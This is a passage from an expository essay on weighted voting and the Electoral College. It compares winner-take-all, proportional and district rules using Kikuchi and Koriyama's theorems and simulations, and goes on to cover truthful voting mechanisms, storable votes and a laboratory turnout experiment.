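Before the 2008 election, for example, a proposed ballot measure in California would have awarded 53 of the state's 55 electors by congressional district. Thomas, Gelman and colleagues (2012) report in *Estimating Partisan Bias of the Electoral College Under Proposed Changes* that the measure's author was a partner in a law firm that had represented the California Republican Party. They estimated that at the Democrats' usual level of support in California, the measure would have moved roughly 20 electors to the Republican candidate. This would have helped the Republican Party at the expense of the majority of California's voters. The measure didn't qualify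 for the ballot.

The model can represent such a motive if we suppose that the legislators who choose a state's rule always want +1 to win. Their best choice is then x = 1 whatever the state's voters want, so the state's whole weight always goes to their own candidate. Winner-take-all is therefore no longer weakly dominant for them. Legislatures came close to the x = 1 rule when they appointed electors themselves.

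Thomas and colleagues note that few states consistently vote for one party's presidential candidates while the other party controls their legislature. The theorem therefore usually predicts the right rule even if legislators care only about their party.

Party motives are a bigger problem for the claim that all groups could gain by changing their rules together. That gain depends on groups caring more about some votes than others, so that each can give way when it has little at stake. A party that wants only to win the presidency has the same stake in every election, and anything that improves one party's chances reduces the other's by the same amount. If each party controls the rules in some states, no change to the rules can benefit both parties, even one that would benefit the average voter in every state.

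Parties in a parliament have more to trade because they vote on many bills, and a party whose members are almost evenly divided on one may be nearly unanimous on the next.

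## What changes when there are many groups

In the imaginary union of Florida, New York and Wyoming, the proportional rule would have cut Wyoming's payoff from 0.250 to 0.034, so Wyoming had good reason to refuse it. That objection depends on the union having only three members. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove in their Theorem 2 that, with enough groups, every group does better when all use the proportional rule than when all use winner-take-all or any other shared rule.

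The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the general proof. The groups' margins must be independent and follow the same distribution, one that favours neither option. The weights must stay within fixed limits as more groups join, so that each group's share of the total shrinks. The common rule must treat the two options alike. Under these assumptions, once there are enough groups, every group, large or small, has a higher payoff under the proportional rule than under any given rival rule.

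### Why the groups stop disagreeing

Suppose that a group has weight w and that its members prefer +1 by a margin θ. It adds w · φ(θ) votes to the lead of +1. Let S be the lead that the other groups give to one side or the other. If S is larger than w · φ(θ), the other groups decide the vote, and they are as likely to help this group as to hurt it, so those cases cancel out on average. The group's payoff therefore comes entirely from the votes it decides. It is the average of

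(size of the margin) × (chance that S is smaller than w · φ(θ))

With many independent groups, S is the sum of many small contributions, so it is approximately normal with mean zero. Its standard deviation is about W · √E[φ(Θ)²], where Θ is a randomly drawn margin and W = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

One group's votes are few compared with that standard deviation. They cover only a narrow strip in the middle of the bell curve, where the curve is almost flat, so the chance of deciding the vote is proportional to the number of votes the group puts behind its majority. Averaging over all margins gives

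payoff ≈ 0.8 × (w/W) × E[Θφ(Θ)] / √E[φ(Θ)²]

(The usual central limit theorem describes the whole bell curve but not the chance of landing in a strip a few votes wide. Kikuchi and Koriyama therefore rely on a more precise "local" limit theorem.)

The rule affects only the last factor, which is the same for every group. A better common rule therefore raises all payoffs by the same percentage, so every group prefers it. In the three-state union, Wyoming could object because winner-take-all gave it far more influence than its weight would suggest. With many groups, a small group's payoff is proportional to its weight under either rule, so it has no such advantage to lose.

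The last factor equals the correlation between Θ and φ(Θ), multiplied by a number that depends only on opinion. A correlation can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when φ(θ) is proportional to θ. The numerator, E[Θφ(Θ)], is large when a group uses most of its weight in the votes its members care most about. The denominator reflects how large a lead the other groups typically have. Winner-take-all increases both, but it increases the denominator more.

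Under winner-take-all, if all margins are equally likely, E[Θφ(Θ)] is 1/2 and E[φ(Θ)²] is 1. The standard deviation of Θ is 1/√3, or 0.577, so the correlation between Θ and φ(Θ) is 0.5/0.577 = 0.866. Every group therefore gets about 13% less than under the proportional rule. The table shows the same calculation for other rules.

| Rule used by every group | Correlation with the margin |
|---|---|
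| Proportional | 1.000 |
| Mixed, 19% of the weight by winner-take-all | 0.989 |
| Whole weight to one side if two thirds of members agree, proportional otherwise | 0.960 |
| Mixed, half of the weight by winner-take-all | 0.945 |
| Whole weight to one side if two thirds of members agree, even split otherwise | 0.943 |
| Winner-take-all | 0.866 |

Even a crude rule that ignores narrow majorities does better than winner-take-all. In the working paper, Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that when there are enough groups, a mixed rule with a smaller winner-take-all share is better for every group. Winner-take-all is the worst of the mixed rules, but it would be even worse if every group always split its weight evenly, because a coin toss would then decide every vote and all payoffs would be zero.

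The loss from winner-take-all also depends on how much majorities vary in size. If every majority were equally large, winner-take-all would lose nothing, because there would be no differences in size to ignore. If margins follow a bell curve around zero, as they do when many voters vote by coin flip, the correlation falls to about 0.8. This matches the one-fifth loss Gelman calculated for an assembly in which every voter belongs to a bloc.

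### Fifty states and the District of Columbia

The theorem doesn't specify how many groups are enough. To find out whether the Electoral College has enough, Kikuchi and Koriyama simulated ten billion elections with the electoral votes of 2020, drawing each state's margin independently, with all margins equally likely. They compared four rule profiles. In the mixed profile, every state awards 102/538 of its weight, or about 19%, by winner-take-all. In the district profile, every state awards two votes by winner-take-all and divides the rest proportionally, so the national total awarded by winner-take-all is also 102 votes. The table gives payoffs for states of selected sizes.

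| Electoral votes | Winner-take-all | Proportional | Mixed | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0113 | 0.0133 | 0.0130 | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 0.0378 | 0.0443 | 0.0436 | 0.0461 |
| 16 | 0.0607 | 0.0711 | 0.0699 | 0.0715 |
| 18 | 0.0684 | 0.0801 | 0.0788 | 0.0800 |
| 29 | 0.1120 | 0.1303 | 0.1284 | 0.1275 |
| 55 (California) | 0.2356 | 0.2614 | 0.2615 | 0.2507 |

In this comparison, fifty-one groups are enough for every state to do better under the proportional profile than under winner-take-all. For most states, the winner-take-all payoff is about 0.85 times the proportional one, close to the predicted 0.866.

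The gains are small in absolute terms. A payoff of 0.0133 instead of 0.0113 means that a voter in a three-vote state gets the preferred president about one more time in a thousand elections, while a Californian does so about 13 more times. This is enough for Pareto dominance, but the gain in a small state like Wyoming is probably too small to motivate voters there to campaign for the change.

California fits the formula less well. Its winner-take-all payoff is 0.90 of its proportional one, so it gains least from the proportional rule in percentage terms. Kikuchi and Koriyama's figures also put California slightly higher under the mixed profile than under the proportional one, at 0.2615 against 0.2614, although they write that all states prefer the proportional profile. The difference has no practical importance and probably comes from California's size. Under the proportional rule, the other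 states' lead has a standard deviation of about 50 votes, and California has 55. Its votes therefore cover a wide part of that lead's bell curve, and adding more weight to an already lopsided result brings less and less. California loses little if some of that weight goes to elections with narrower margins.

The theorem applies poorly to most parliaments, where a handful of parties hold nearly all the seats. With so few parties, a small one can be in Wyoming's original position and have strong reason to defend winner-take-all.

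### How the district rule helps small states

In the model, the district rule adds this amount to the lead of option +1:

w · φ(θ) = c · sgn θ + (w − c) · θ

Here c is the fixed amount of weight that goes to the group's overall winner. In Maine and Nebraska, c is 2. Two votes are two thirds of a three-vote state's weight but less than 4% of California's. Small states therefore stay close to winner-take-all, the best rule for each state individually, while large states nearly abandon it.

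The correlation formula can be adapted to show how much this helps. If all margins are equally likely, the average of θ times the group's contribution is c/2 + (w − c)/3. With c = 2 this equals (w + 1)/3, compared with w/3 under the proportional rule. A state's payoff is then proportional to w + 1 instead of w, as if each state had received one more electoral vote, which is a third more for a three-vote state and less than 2% more for California. But the extra weight enlarges the lead that a state must overcome, which lowers everyone's payoff by about 6%. The two effects balance at about 17 votes, in agreement with the simulation's crossover between 16 and 18.

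Kikuchi and Koriyama prove a general version of this in their Theorem 3. With enough groups, and for any rule that all the groups might share, groups below some cut-off weight do better under the district profile than under the shared rule, and groups above it do worse. The cut-off can lie at the top or bottom of the range of weights, in which case one profile is better for practically every group.

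Their Theorem 4 shows that the district profile distributes payoffs more equally than any common rule does. Under a common rule, a group's payoff is roughly proportional to its weight. The district profile adds the same amount to every group's payoff, so the groups with the lowest payoffs receive a larger share of the total, however many of those groups one counts. Economists call this Lorenz dominance. In the simulation, California's payoff is about 20 times that of a three-vote state under the proportional profile and 15 times under the district profile.

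This comparison counts every state equally, whatever its population. In the simulation, 44 of the 51 jurisdictions do better under the district profile than under the proportional one, but the seven that don't include California, Texas, Florida and New York. When states are weighted by their seats in the House of Representatives, a rough measure of population, the average payoff is 0.085 under winner-take-all, 0.096 under the district profile and 0.097 under the proportional one. The district profile thus achieves most of the average gain over winner-take-all and spreads it more widely. It raises every state's payoff over winner-take-all, by 48% for three-vote states and 6% for California.

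It isn't Pareto efficient, however, because each state still casts two of its votes the same way whether the majority is narrow or large. According to the formula, all states would gain slightly more if each contributed an amount proportional to (w + 1) · θ. The improvement would be less than 1%, which is small enough to give up for a rule that is much easier to explain.

### Real districts are winner-take-all too

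Maine and Nebraska award their remaining electoral votes to the winner of each district, but the model divides them proportionally. A candidate with 45% of the popular vote in every district would get none of these electoral votes under the states' rule and 45% of them under the model. The states' rule replaces one large winner-take-all contest with several small ones, so the theorems about the district profile don't apply to it directly.

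Past elections suggest that the difference matters. Mathews, Boudreau and colleagues (2025), in *Congressional District Level Allocation of Electoral College Votes*, recalculated every presidential election from 1952 to 2024 as if all states had used the Maine and Nebraska rule. The popular-vote winner would still have lost in 2000 and 2016, and would also have lost in 1960 and 2012. Barack Obama won the popular vote in 2012 by almost four percentage points, yet Mitt Romney would have beaten him by 274 electors to 264. In 2000 the rule would have widened George W. Bush's lead from 271–267 to 288–250.

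The district rule can bring candidates' shares of electors closer to their shares of the vote on the whole and still make inversions more likely. Miller (2021), in *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, measured how far above half of the two-party vote a candidate could finish and still lose. Shifting every state's 2016 result by the same number of points, he found that Hillary Clinton, who had 51.1%, needed 51.5% under winner-take-all and would have needed 53.0% with districts. Districts would have given her 248 electors instead of 233, which is closer to her share of the vote, but she would have needed a larger swing to win.

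Miller found that the district rule has favoured Republicans since 1952, and more strongly in recent years, presumably because Republicans drew many of the districts after 2010. But the bias can't come only from that decade's gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to help a party. Thomas and colleagues found that elections from 1956 to 2004 would also have had a lasting Republican bias if every state had used districts. Under the existing rules, they could not distinguish the bias from zero in any election since 1976.

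They attributed the Republican advantage to the two statewide electors, because less populous states tend to vote Republican. That explanation seems incomplete, since those electors exist under winner-take-all as well. How voters are spread among districts probably contributes too. A party wastes votes if its supporters live mostly in a few districts that it wins by huge margins, whether they chose to live there or a legislature drew the lines around them.

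If districts decided presidential elections, legislatures would also have more reason to gerrymander them. Mathews and colleagues point out that a favourable map could then help a party win the presidency as well as Congress. Dividing a state's electoral votes proportionally avoids this problem because the division depends only on the statewide vote.

### When opinion moves across the whole country

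Unlike the general proof, Theorem 2 doesn't allow for national swings in opinion, which make the choice of rule less important. If opinion moves strongly towards one candidate everywhere, that candidate usually wins under either rule, so the rules mainly produce different winners in close elections. If margins are independent and equally likely, the normal approximation implies that the winner-take-all and proportional profiles would produce different winners in about one election in six. Actual conflicts between the electoral vote and the popular vote are less common. Miller counts four such inversions in the 49 elections from 1828 to 2020, or 8%. Geruso and colleagues, whose statistical models include national swings, estimate a rate of 5.9% from elections between 1964 and 2016. The simulated gain of about 17% for most states is therefore probably too large for real elections.

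The assumption that no state leans towards either party is a bigger problem for the claim that every state gains. By Miller's method, a Democrat would have needed about 50.5% of the two-party vote in 2016 if all states had divided their electors proportionally, compared with 51.5% under winner-take-all. The change would have made a Democratic president somewhat more likely, so most voters in a state that nearly always votes Republican would have got the president they wanted less often. The general theorem still guarantees that some profile would benefit every state, but with leanings like these it need not be the proportional one.

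Kikuchi and Koriyama deliberately leave out such leanings because they want to judge the rules without considering which groups currently favour which option. That is a sensible standard for a constitution, because party loyalties change over time. Geruso and colleagues find that the Electoral College favoured Democrats between 1872 and 1888 and has favoured Republicans in recent decades. However, legislators who vote on a reform know how their state leans now, so they may reject a change that would appeal to someone without that knowledge.

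### Whole electors and past elections

The proportional rule in the model can divide a state's weight into fractions, but electoral votes can only be divided in whole numbers. If each share is rounded to the nearest whole number, a three-vote state splits 2–1 unless the winner gets more than five sixths of the vote, and a four-vote state splits 2–2 unless the winner gets more than 62.5%.

Rounding does little damage if all margins are equally likely, as in the simulation. The three-vote state then gives all its electors to one candidate in a third of elections, and the four-vote state splits its electors evenly in only a quarter. Real results are usually much closer to 50–50, so many states would give the winner a lead of one elector or none, which is the problem that Amendment 36 raised for Colorado.

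The estimated effects of dividing electors proportionally nationwide reflect both rounding and the remaining differences in weight. *In a Close Race, the Less Popular Candidate Has a 45% Chance* (University of Texas at Austin, 2019) reports an early version of results by Geruso and his co-authors. They estimate that the change would reduce the chance of an inversion in a close election from 45% to 36%, but that 95% of the remaining inversions would favour Republicans.

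A small bias is enough to produce those figures, even though they make the proportional rule look ineffective and heavily biased. If Democrats need 50.5% of the two-party vote, they lose almost every election in which they lead by less than one percentage point. These losses are all inversions in favour of Republicans, and they make up roughly half of all elections decided by less than a point. The advantage of the proportional rule appears at wider margins. Geruso and colleagues estimate that, under the current rules, a Democrat who wins the popular vote by three points has a 15% chance of losing the election. With a threshold of 50.5%, that candidate would win comfortably.

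The results of recalculating an election depend on whether the method divides electors into fractions and how it treats smaller parties. Miller divided electors into fractions between the two main parties only. Clinton would have won under this method in 2016 with about 272.4 electors, and Joe Biden in 2020 with about 278.7. Clinton's total is so close to the 270 needed that rounding, or giving a few electors to smaller parties, could have left her without a majority.

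Unequal weights also keep the proportional rule from reproducing the popular vote. National Popular Vote's *Analysis of Seven Proposals for Presidential Election Reform* (2024) lists inequalities between voters that would remain if states divided whole electors proportionally, including a 3.81-to-1 inequality caused by the electors tied to Senate seats and a 1.67-to-1 inequality in favour of voters in states with low turnout. *Are Presidential Inversions Inevitable?* (Cervas and Grofman, 2019) classifies reforms by whether they change the weights, the winner-take-all rule or both. Correcting the weights alone does little to prevent inversions. Geruso and colleagues removed the two electors that each state receives for its senators but kept winner-take-all. The chance of an inversion in an election decided by less than a point fell only from 42.4% to 41.6%, although the system became fairer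 between the parties. Miller made each state's weight exactly proportional to the votes cast there, which would have prevented the inversion of 2000 but created one in 1916.

Changing how states cast their electoral votes, without changing how many each state has, can increase partisan bias. In the decades after the Civil War, Black residents of the South counted toward their states' electors, but Southern states prevented many of them from voting. Each Southern elector therefore represented unusually few votes, which helped the Democrats who controlled the region. Democrats also won Southern states by enormous margins, which wasted votes under winner-take-all and partly offset that advantage. Miller finds that the proportional rule, by removing only the offset, would have produced a huge Democratic bias from 1880 to 1956.

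This is consistent with Theorem 2, which takes the weights as given and is about each group's payoff, not whether the decision agrees with the popular vote. A change can raise every group's payoff and still leave inversions possible, because some people's votes carry more weight than others'.

All these recalculations keep the original votes, although candidates would campaign differently under another rule. Geruso and colleagues roughly allowed for this by letting behaviour change as states became more or less competitive. Inversions were then generally somewhat more common than with fixed votes.

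## Why no voting scheme fully escapes the problem

In the model so far, the groups choose their internal rules, but the final step is always to add up the weights and pick the option with more. A constitution could use a different final step, such as one that discounted the votes of any group that kept claiming to be unanimous. In the working paper, Kikuchi and Koriyama found that, for a single decision between two options, no change to the final step can remove the dilemma unless it lets one group dictate the result.

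In this model, each group is a single agent that privately knows how strongly it prefers +1 to −1. This strength, θ, still runs from −1 to 1. Each agent reports a number in that range, which may differ from its true θ, and a scheme turns the reports into a decision, possibly using a lottery. The weighted vote is one such scheme, and a group's internal rule determines what it reports. A group with the proportional rule reports its margin honestly, while a group with the winner-take-all rule always reports 1 or −1.

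A scheme is truthful, or what economists call Bayesian incentive compatible, if no agent can expect to gain by misreporting when all the others report honestly. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be an agent's best choice whatever the others report. It is enough to consider schemes that ask agents directly for their preferences, because such schemes can reproduce any equilibrium of a more complicated one.

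The result needs no assumption about opinion beyond the one in the general proof. Under that assumption, a scheme for a single decision between two options is both truthful and Pareto efficient only if the decision always follows the same agent's preference.

### Why honesty and efficiency conflict

An efficient scheme must follow the sign of a weighted sum of the true margins, as the efficient rule profiles do. Suppose such a scheme gives two agents, A and B, equal influence. A's margin is 0.1, and B honestly reports a margin that is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If A is also honest, +1 wins 55% of the time and A's expected payoff is 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01. A does better by reporting 1, because +1 then always wins and A's payoff is 0.1.

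Every efficient scheme without a dictator has at least one agent with some influence but no more than half of the total. That agent gains by reporting 1 or −1, for the same reason that winner-take-all is weakly dominant for a group.

A truthful scheme has to remove the reward for exaggerating. If reporting 0.9 gave +1 a better chance of winning than reporting 0.1, every agent that preferred +1, however slightly, would report 0.9. In a truthful scheme, an agent's report can therefore affect +1's chance of winning only through its sign, not its size. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) states this condition for agents whose preferences are independent. The efficient scheme above violates it, because the chance that +1 wins rises from 50% to 100% as A's reported margin rises from 0 to 1.

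The condition applies to an agent's average chance over everything the others might report, so intensities can still affect the decision in particular cases. When preferences are correlated, a strong supporter of +1 may expect different reports from the other agents than a weak supporter does, and a scheme can sometimes use this difference to tell the two apart. Such a scheme still can't be fully efficient, but Kikuchi and Koriyama credit Schmitz and Tröger (2012) with showing that it can do better than majority rule.

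### The best truthful scheme

Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, found that the truthful scheme with the highest total payoff is a weighted majority vote in which each agent's weight equals its expected gain when its preferred option wins. Only the side each agent takes affects the result. When the agents are groups, this is a winner-take-all vote with the weights that Barberà and Jackson recommended for blocs.

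The groups with weights of 10, 8 and 5 already have that scheme, because their expected total gains are in the same ratio as their weights. The profile that would raise all three payoffs from 0.250 to 0.271 depends on the groups reporting their margins honestly, and no truthful scheme for a single vote can raise all three payoffs.

This weakens the case against winner-take-all when only the group knows its members' opinions, as may be true of a political party. It matters less for American states because they publish their vote counts. A binding agreement could apply a formula to those counts without relying on what any state chose to report.

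Economists often make people reveal how much they care by charging them for influence, but voting systems rarely allow payments. Kwiek (2017), in *Efficient Voting with Penalties*, considered penalties that hurt one voter without benefiting anyone else. These can reveal how strongly voters feel even when there are only two options, but they are wasteful. Kwiek found that the best scheme uses penalties only if strength of feeling varies a good deal among voters. Otherwise, a weighted majority vote without penalties is better.

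Recording how strongly members feel can also help when a scheme must treat all members alike. Azrieli, Jain and Kim give an example in which three members vote on a reform. Two of them almost always stand to gain 10 or lose 100, and the third to gain or lose 1, with even odds in each case. If the vote records only who is for and against, the best rule is unanimity, with an average total gain of about 2.6. A scheme that also records how strongly members feel, and gives them no reason to lie about it, can raise this to about 5, because it in effect lets the two members with high stakes decide.

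The extra gain comes from finding out who usually has more at stake. A system that can weight groups differently can do this without asking members how strongly they feel. The scheme is also fragile, because it depends on everyone knowing exactly how likely each member is to hold each view. It would fail the stricter test of strategy-proofness.

### Three or more options

With two options, a scheme can offer an agent only a better or worse chance of winning, and everyone on the same side wants the better chance. A third option allows a trade. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) uses the example of a couple choosing a restaurant. One partner prefers Italian food to English and English to Chinese, and the other has the opposite ranking. English food is the compromise, and each partner privately knows its value to them, t, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and their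 worst option 0.

If the partners count equally, efficiency requires the compromise whenever their two values add up to more than 1. Suppose a coin toss between the two favourites settles the other cases, and all values of t are equally likely. A partner who reports the value x then gets the compromise with probability x, if the other partner is honest. The expected payoff is

x · t + (1 − x) × 0.5

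A partner with t = 0.4 gets 0.46 by reporting honestly and 0.5 by reporting 0. A partner with t = 0.6 gets 0.56 by reporting honestly and 0.6 by reporting 1. Both gain by exaggerating, in opposite directions.

A better scheme makes partners give up some of their chance of getting their favourite in return for a higher chance of the compromise. Only a partner who values the compromise highly will accept that trade. Börgers and Postl prove that no version of this trade is fully efficient, but they calculate that the best truthful scheme loses only about 0.015% of the couple's total expected payoff. It differs from the efficient rule mainly by rejecting the compromise when either partner values it at less than about 0.08. The loss stayed below 0.025% for all 100 distributions of t that they tried.

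That small figure doesn't apply to the groups' dilemma. In the restaurant model, every agent has the same stake in the decision as a whole, since the favourite is always worth 1 and the worst option 0. The groups lose under winner-take-all because a vote can matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

Adding options doesn't enable a voting scheme to measure the overall size of an agent's stakes. An agent whose stakes all double still prefers the same lotteries as before, so a scheme cannot make that agent choose differently. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016, the working-paper version of a 2020 article) shows that truthful schemes must ignore such changes of scale if the chances of each option vary continuously with the reports. Under a stricter form of continuity, a truthful scheme can use only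 each agent's ranking of the options. These conditions matter, because Semin Kim constructed a truthful scheme for three options that uses the intensity of agents' preferences and achieves a higher total payoff than any scheme based on rankings alone.

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, except in special cases, schemes that choose at random are not Pareto efficient, even when the randomness encourages people to reveal their private information honestly.

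#### The general theorem

In a 2024 article, Kikuchi and Koriyama extended their impossibility result to any number of agents and options. Each agent gives each option a value between 0 and 1. These values must vary continuously and every combination must be possible, but the values can be correlated in any way. Again, only a dictatorship is both truthful and Pareto efficient.

The proof also relies on the fact that an agent can gain by exaggerating its preferences. An efficient scheme must choose the option with the largest weighted sum of values. Suppose an agent values three options at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Reporting 1, 0.5 and 0 instead can only help the agent's favourite and hurt its least favourite. If the agent has some influence but no more than half of the total, the false report sometimes improves the result for that agent and never makes it worse.

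Kikuchi and Koriyama's earlier result covered only two options. Ehlers and colleagues had already proved the impossibility for any number, but they assumed that an agent's own preferences reveal nothing about anyone else's. That is a poor description of states or parties, whose opinions often move together. It was also unclear whether the impossibility would survive without that assumption. Börgers and Postl point out that when agents can pay one another, correlated preferences sometimes make full efficiency possible. The 2024 theorem rules this out for schemes without payments. (The restaurant example lies outside the theorem, because both partners' rankings are known in advance and so some combinations of values are impossible.)

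The theorem doesn't measure how much efficiency truthful schemes must give up, and Kikuchi and Koriyama leave open which truthful scheme is best.

In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. With three or more options, voters can sometimes gain by ranking them dishonestly, even if the vote ignores how strongly they prefer one option to another. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s shows that if any of the options can win and no lottery is involved, only a dictatorship makes honest ranking the best choice in every situation.

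This limits the advice a group can take from the two-option model. Suppose a state's voters prefer candidate X to Y and Y to Z, but X has no chance nationally. The state may do better by giving its electors to Y instead of X. It would still want to use its whole weight, but not necessarily for the candidate its majority likes best.

### Linking several decisions

Groups that decide many issues together can give way on one in exchange for getting their way on another. Suppose groups A and B have equal weight and always disagree. On each of two issues, each group's majority has a margin of either 0.9 or 0.1, independently and with equal probability. If the groups vote on each issue separately, both use their whole weight, every vote is a tie, and a coin toss decides. Each group's expected payoff is zero.

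Now suppose each group must mark exactly one of the two issues as important. If they mark different issues, each wins the one it marked. If they mark the same issue, both issues go to a coin toss. A group therefore never does worse by marking the issue on which its margin is larger, whatever the other group does.

Suppose A has margins of 0.9 and 0.1. Half the time, B marks the second issue, so A wins the first and loses the second, for a payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other half, A's expected payoff is zero, so the average is 0.4. A's two margins differ only half the time, so its expected payoff before it knows them is 0.2.

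Alessandra Casella's storable votes allow more flexibility because voters can save votes from one decision and cast them on a later one. In the example, each group has two votes to use over the two issues, and a group with equal margins can cast one on each. *Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) discusses storable votes alongside schemes like the one above.

| Scheme | Each group's total payoff over two issues |
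|---|---|
| Separate votes | 0 |
| Each group marks one issue | 0.2 |
| Storable votes, second margin still unknown | 0.2 |
| Storable votes, both margins known | 0.3 |
| The larger margin always wins | 0.4 |

A group that doesn't yet know its margin on the second issue spends both votes on the first if its margin there is 0.9 and saves both if it is 0.1. Knowing both margins helps because a group with equal margins can then spread its votes. As a result, a group with unequal margins always wins the issue it cares about more, unless the other group has concentrated its votes on the same issue.

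Groups exaggerate again, however, if margins can take any value. A group with margins of 0.51 and 0.50 would put both votes on the first issue, just as a group with margins of 0.9 and 0.1 would. Storable votes then work no better than letting each group mark one issue. If all margins from 0 to 1 are equally likely, both schemes achieve half of the possible gain.

Whoever sets the agenda can also exploit storable votes. If B chooses the second issue, B can pick one that matters greatly to A. A then saves its votes for that issue, and B wins the first.

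#### Many issues

Linking works better as the number of issues grows. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) require each agent to report each preference about as often as it would be expected to arise. They prove that linking enough independent copies of the same decision under this rule makes the loss from private information negligible. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the published article but confirmed the theorem.

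In the example with margins of 0.9 and 0.1, a budget for K issues requires each group to mark exactly half of them as important. A group loses out when its margin is large on more or fewer than half of the issues. The share of the possible gain that the groups miss equals the chance that K coin flips give equal numbers of heads and tails, which is about 0.8/√K.

| Number of issues | Share of the possible gain achieved |
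|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 92% |

To set the budget, the designer has to know how often each strength of preference occurs. The issues also have to be independent. If a crisis makes every issue urgent for one group, that group has to understate its concern on half of them to stay within the budget. Storable votes don't require the designer to know these frequencies, but to decide how many votes to save, voters need some idea of what will come up later.

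Groups that meet regularly may manage without a formal budget. Macé and Treibich (2024) find in *Repeated Majority Voting* that repetition can make majority voting much more efficient. Members sometimes vote against their immediate preference in the group's long-term interest, which is a form of vote trading over time. This may help explain why committees so often reach consensus, and it gives a reason for requiring more than a simple majority.

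Suppose A and B vote repeatedly and can see each other's margins. They agree that the larger margin wins, and that if either breaks the agreement, both will permanently go back to using their whole weight. Yielding when its margin is 0.1 leaves a group 0.1 worse off than a coin toss would, while the agreement is worth 0.2 to it in each later vote. The group therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values each vote at least a third as much as the one before. If margins are private, each group can claim that every issue is vital, so each has to track how often the other refuses to yield.

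Another way to link votes is to adjust the weights after each result. In *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) compare second-round weights for people who lost the first round. They also examine how strategic voting affects the scheme, since people can have a reason to misreport their preferences in the first round if the result changes their weight in the second.

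All these schemes suit parliaments better than presidential elections. A parliament may vote on a hundred bills within a few years, but a hundred presidential elections would take four centuries, and few voters would give up a president they wanted now for more influence over elections held long after they die.

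## How internal rules affect turnout and campaigning

The theorems about internal rules assume that everyone votes and that candidates do nothing to change anyone's mind. In real elections, many people don't vote, and campaigns spend heavily on persuading those who do. How a group casts its voting weight affects both turnout and campaigning.

### When voting has a cost

Voting takes time and effort. A voter who cares only about the result weighs these against the value of winning, multiplied by how much one more vote raises the chance of winning. If a win is worth 1,000 points and a vote raises the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, voting is worth 60 points, so the voter turns out only if they value the time and effort at less than 60 points.

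Under winner-take-all, a vote can matter only if the rest of the group is almost evenly split. Under the proportional rule, the split at which a vote can matter depends on how the other groups vote. Suppose a group has a weight of 100 and the other groups give option −1 a lead of 41. Option +1 then needs more than half of the group's votes to win under winner-take-all, but more than 70.5% under the proportional rule, because a share of 70.5% gives it a lead of 41 within the group, which only cancels the other groups' lead.

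The table shows how much one supporter of +1 can raise the chance of winning by voting in this group, if ten other members are certain to vote.

| Chance that each other member prefers +1 | Winner-take-all | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 10.3 points | 26.7 points |

Members of this group have a stronger reason to vote under winner-take-all when the group is evenly divided, and under the proportional rule when it leans heavily towards +1. If the other groups' lead were above 100, nobody in this group would have a reason to vote under either rule.

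Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey, in *Turnout and Power Sharing*, found a similar pattern in a single electorate with two parties. In their model, and broadly in their laboratory experiment, turnout is higher under winner-take-all when the parties have about equal support, and higher under proportional power sharing when one party is clearly behind. Their proportional system divides power itself between the parties, whereas in a two-stage vote one option still wins outright.

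Theory also predicts that members of the smaller camp often vote at a higher rate. Suppose four people prefer +1 and two prefer −1, they decide by majority, and each person has a 30% chance of voting. If one +1 supporter decides to vote for certain, +1's chance of winning rises by about 28 percentage points compared with that person abstaining. The same decision by a −1 supporter raises −1's chance by about 33 points. Members of the larger camp can more safely rely on one another to vote. Herrera and colleagues call the smaller camp's higher turnout underdog compensation. It is only partial, so the larger camp should still be ahead on average.

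The proportional rule gives local minorities a further reason to vote, because an extra vote changes the percentages more when it goes to the smaller camp. If a group with a weight of 100 splits 7–3, the majority's option leads by 40. An eighth vote for the majority would raise that lead by 5.5, while a fourth vote for the minority would cut it by 12.7.

### The turnout experiment

In *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave in such votes. They ran eight laboratory sessions with 21 subjects each, 168 in all. The subjects made up one group, and a computer ran two others. The experiment covered 18 group configurations and used both the winner-take-all rule and the proportional rule.

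Each subject supported one of two options and decided whether to vote for it or abstain. Voting cost between 0 and 200 points, and subjects received 1,000 points if their preferred option won, whether or not they had voted. A subject who wanted only to earn points should therefore have voted at any cost if doing so raised the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. If voting raised the chance by less, the subject should have voted only when the cost was low enough.

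Subjects in the local majority voted significantly more often than the theory predicted, and those in the local minority voted significantly less often. Hizen and colleagues call the first pattern the behavioural bandwagon effect. They call the second the Titanic effect because people abandon a side that looks likely to lose, as they would a sinking ship. Both effects were stronger under the proportional rule.

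The results show lower turnout than predicted. This is a problem for the proportional rule, because part of its appeal is that a minority's votes still count when it loses locally. A member of a local minority who understood the arithmetic would often see a good reason to vote, but the subjects may have paid more attention to which side was ahead in their own group. The results don't establish that this was why turnout was lower.

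These choices also made welfare more unequal than predicted, again more so under the proportional rule. Welfare here means a subject's winnings minus the cost of voting. A minority member who abstains saves that cost but makes everyone on their side less likely to win 1,000 points. Extra votes from the majority make its members more likely to win, at the minority's expense.

The theory predicts a different distribution of welfare under each rule, so a larger departure from the prediction under the proportional rule doesn't by itself mean that this rule produced more inequality than winner-take-all. Welfare can be further from the prediction under one rule and still be distributed more equally, if the predicted distribution was more equal to begin with.

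Using computer-run groups makes it easier to tell how one group responds to the others, because with three groups of people, a change of rule would affect turnout in all of them at once. But the experiment then can't show how real groups would adjust to one another.

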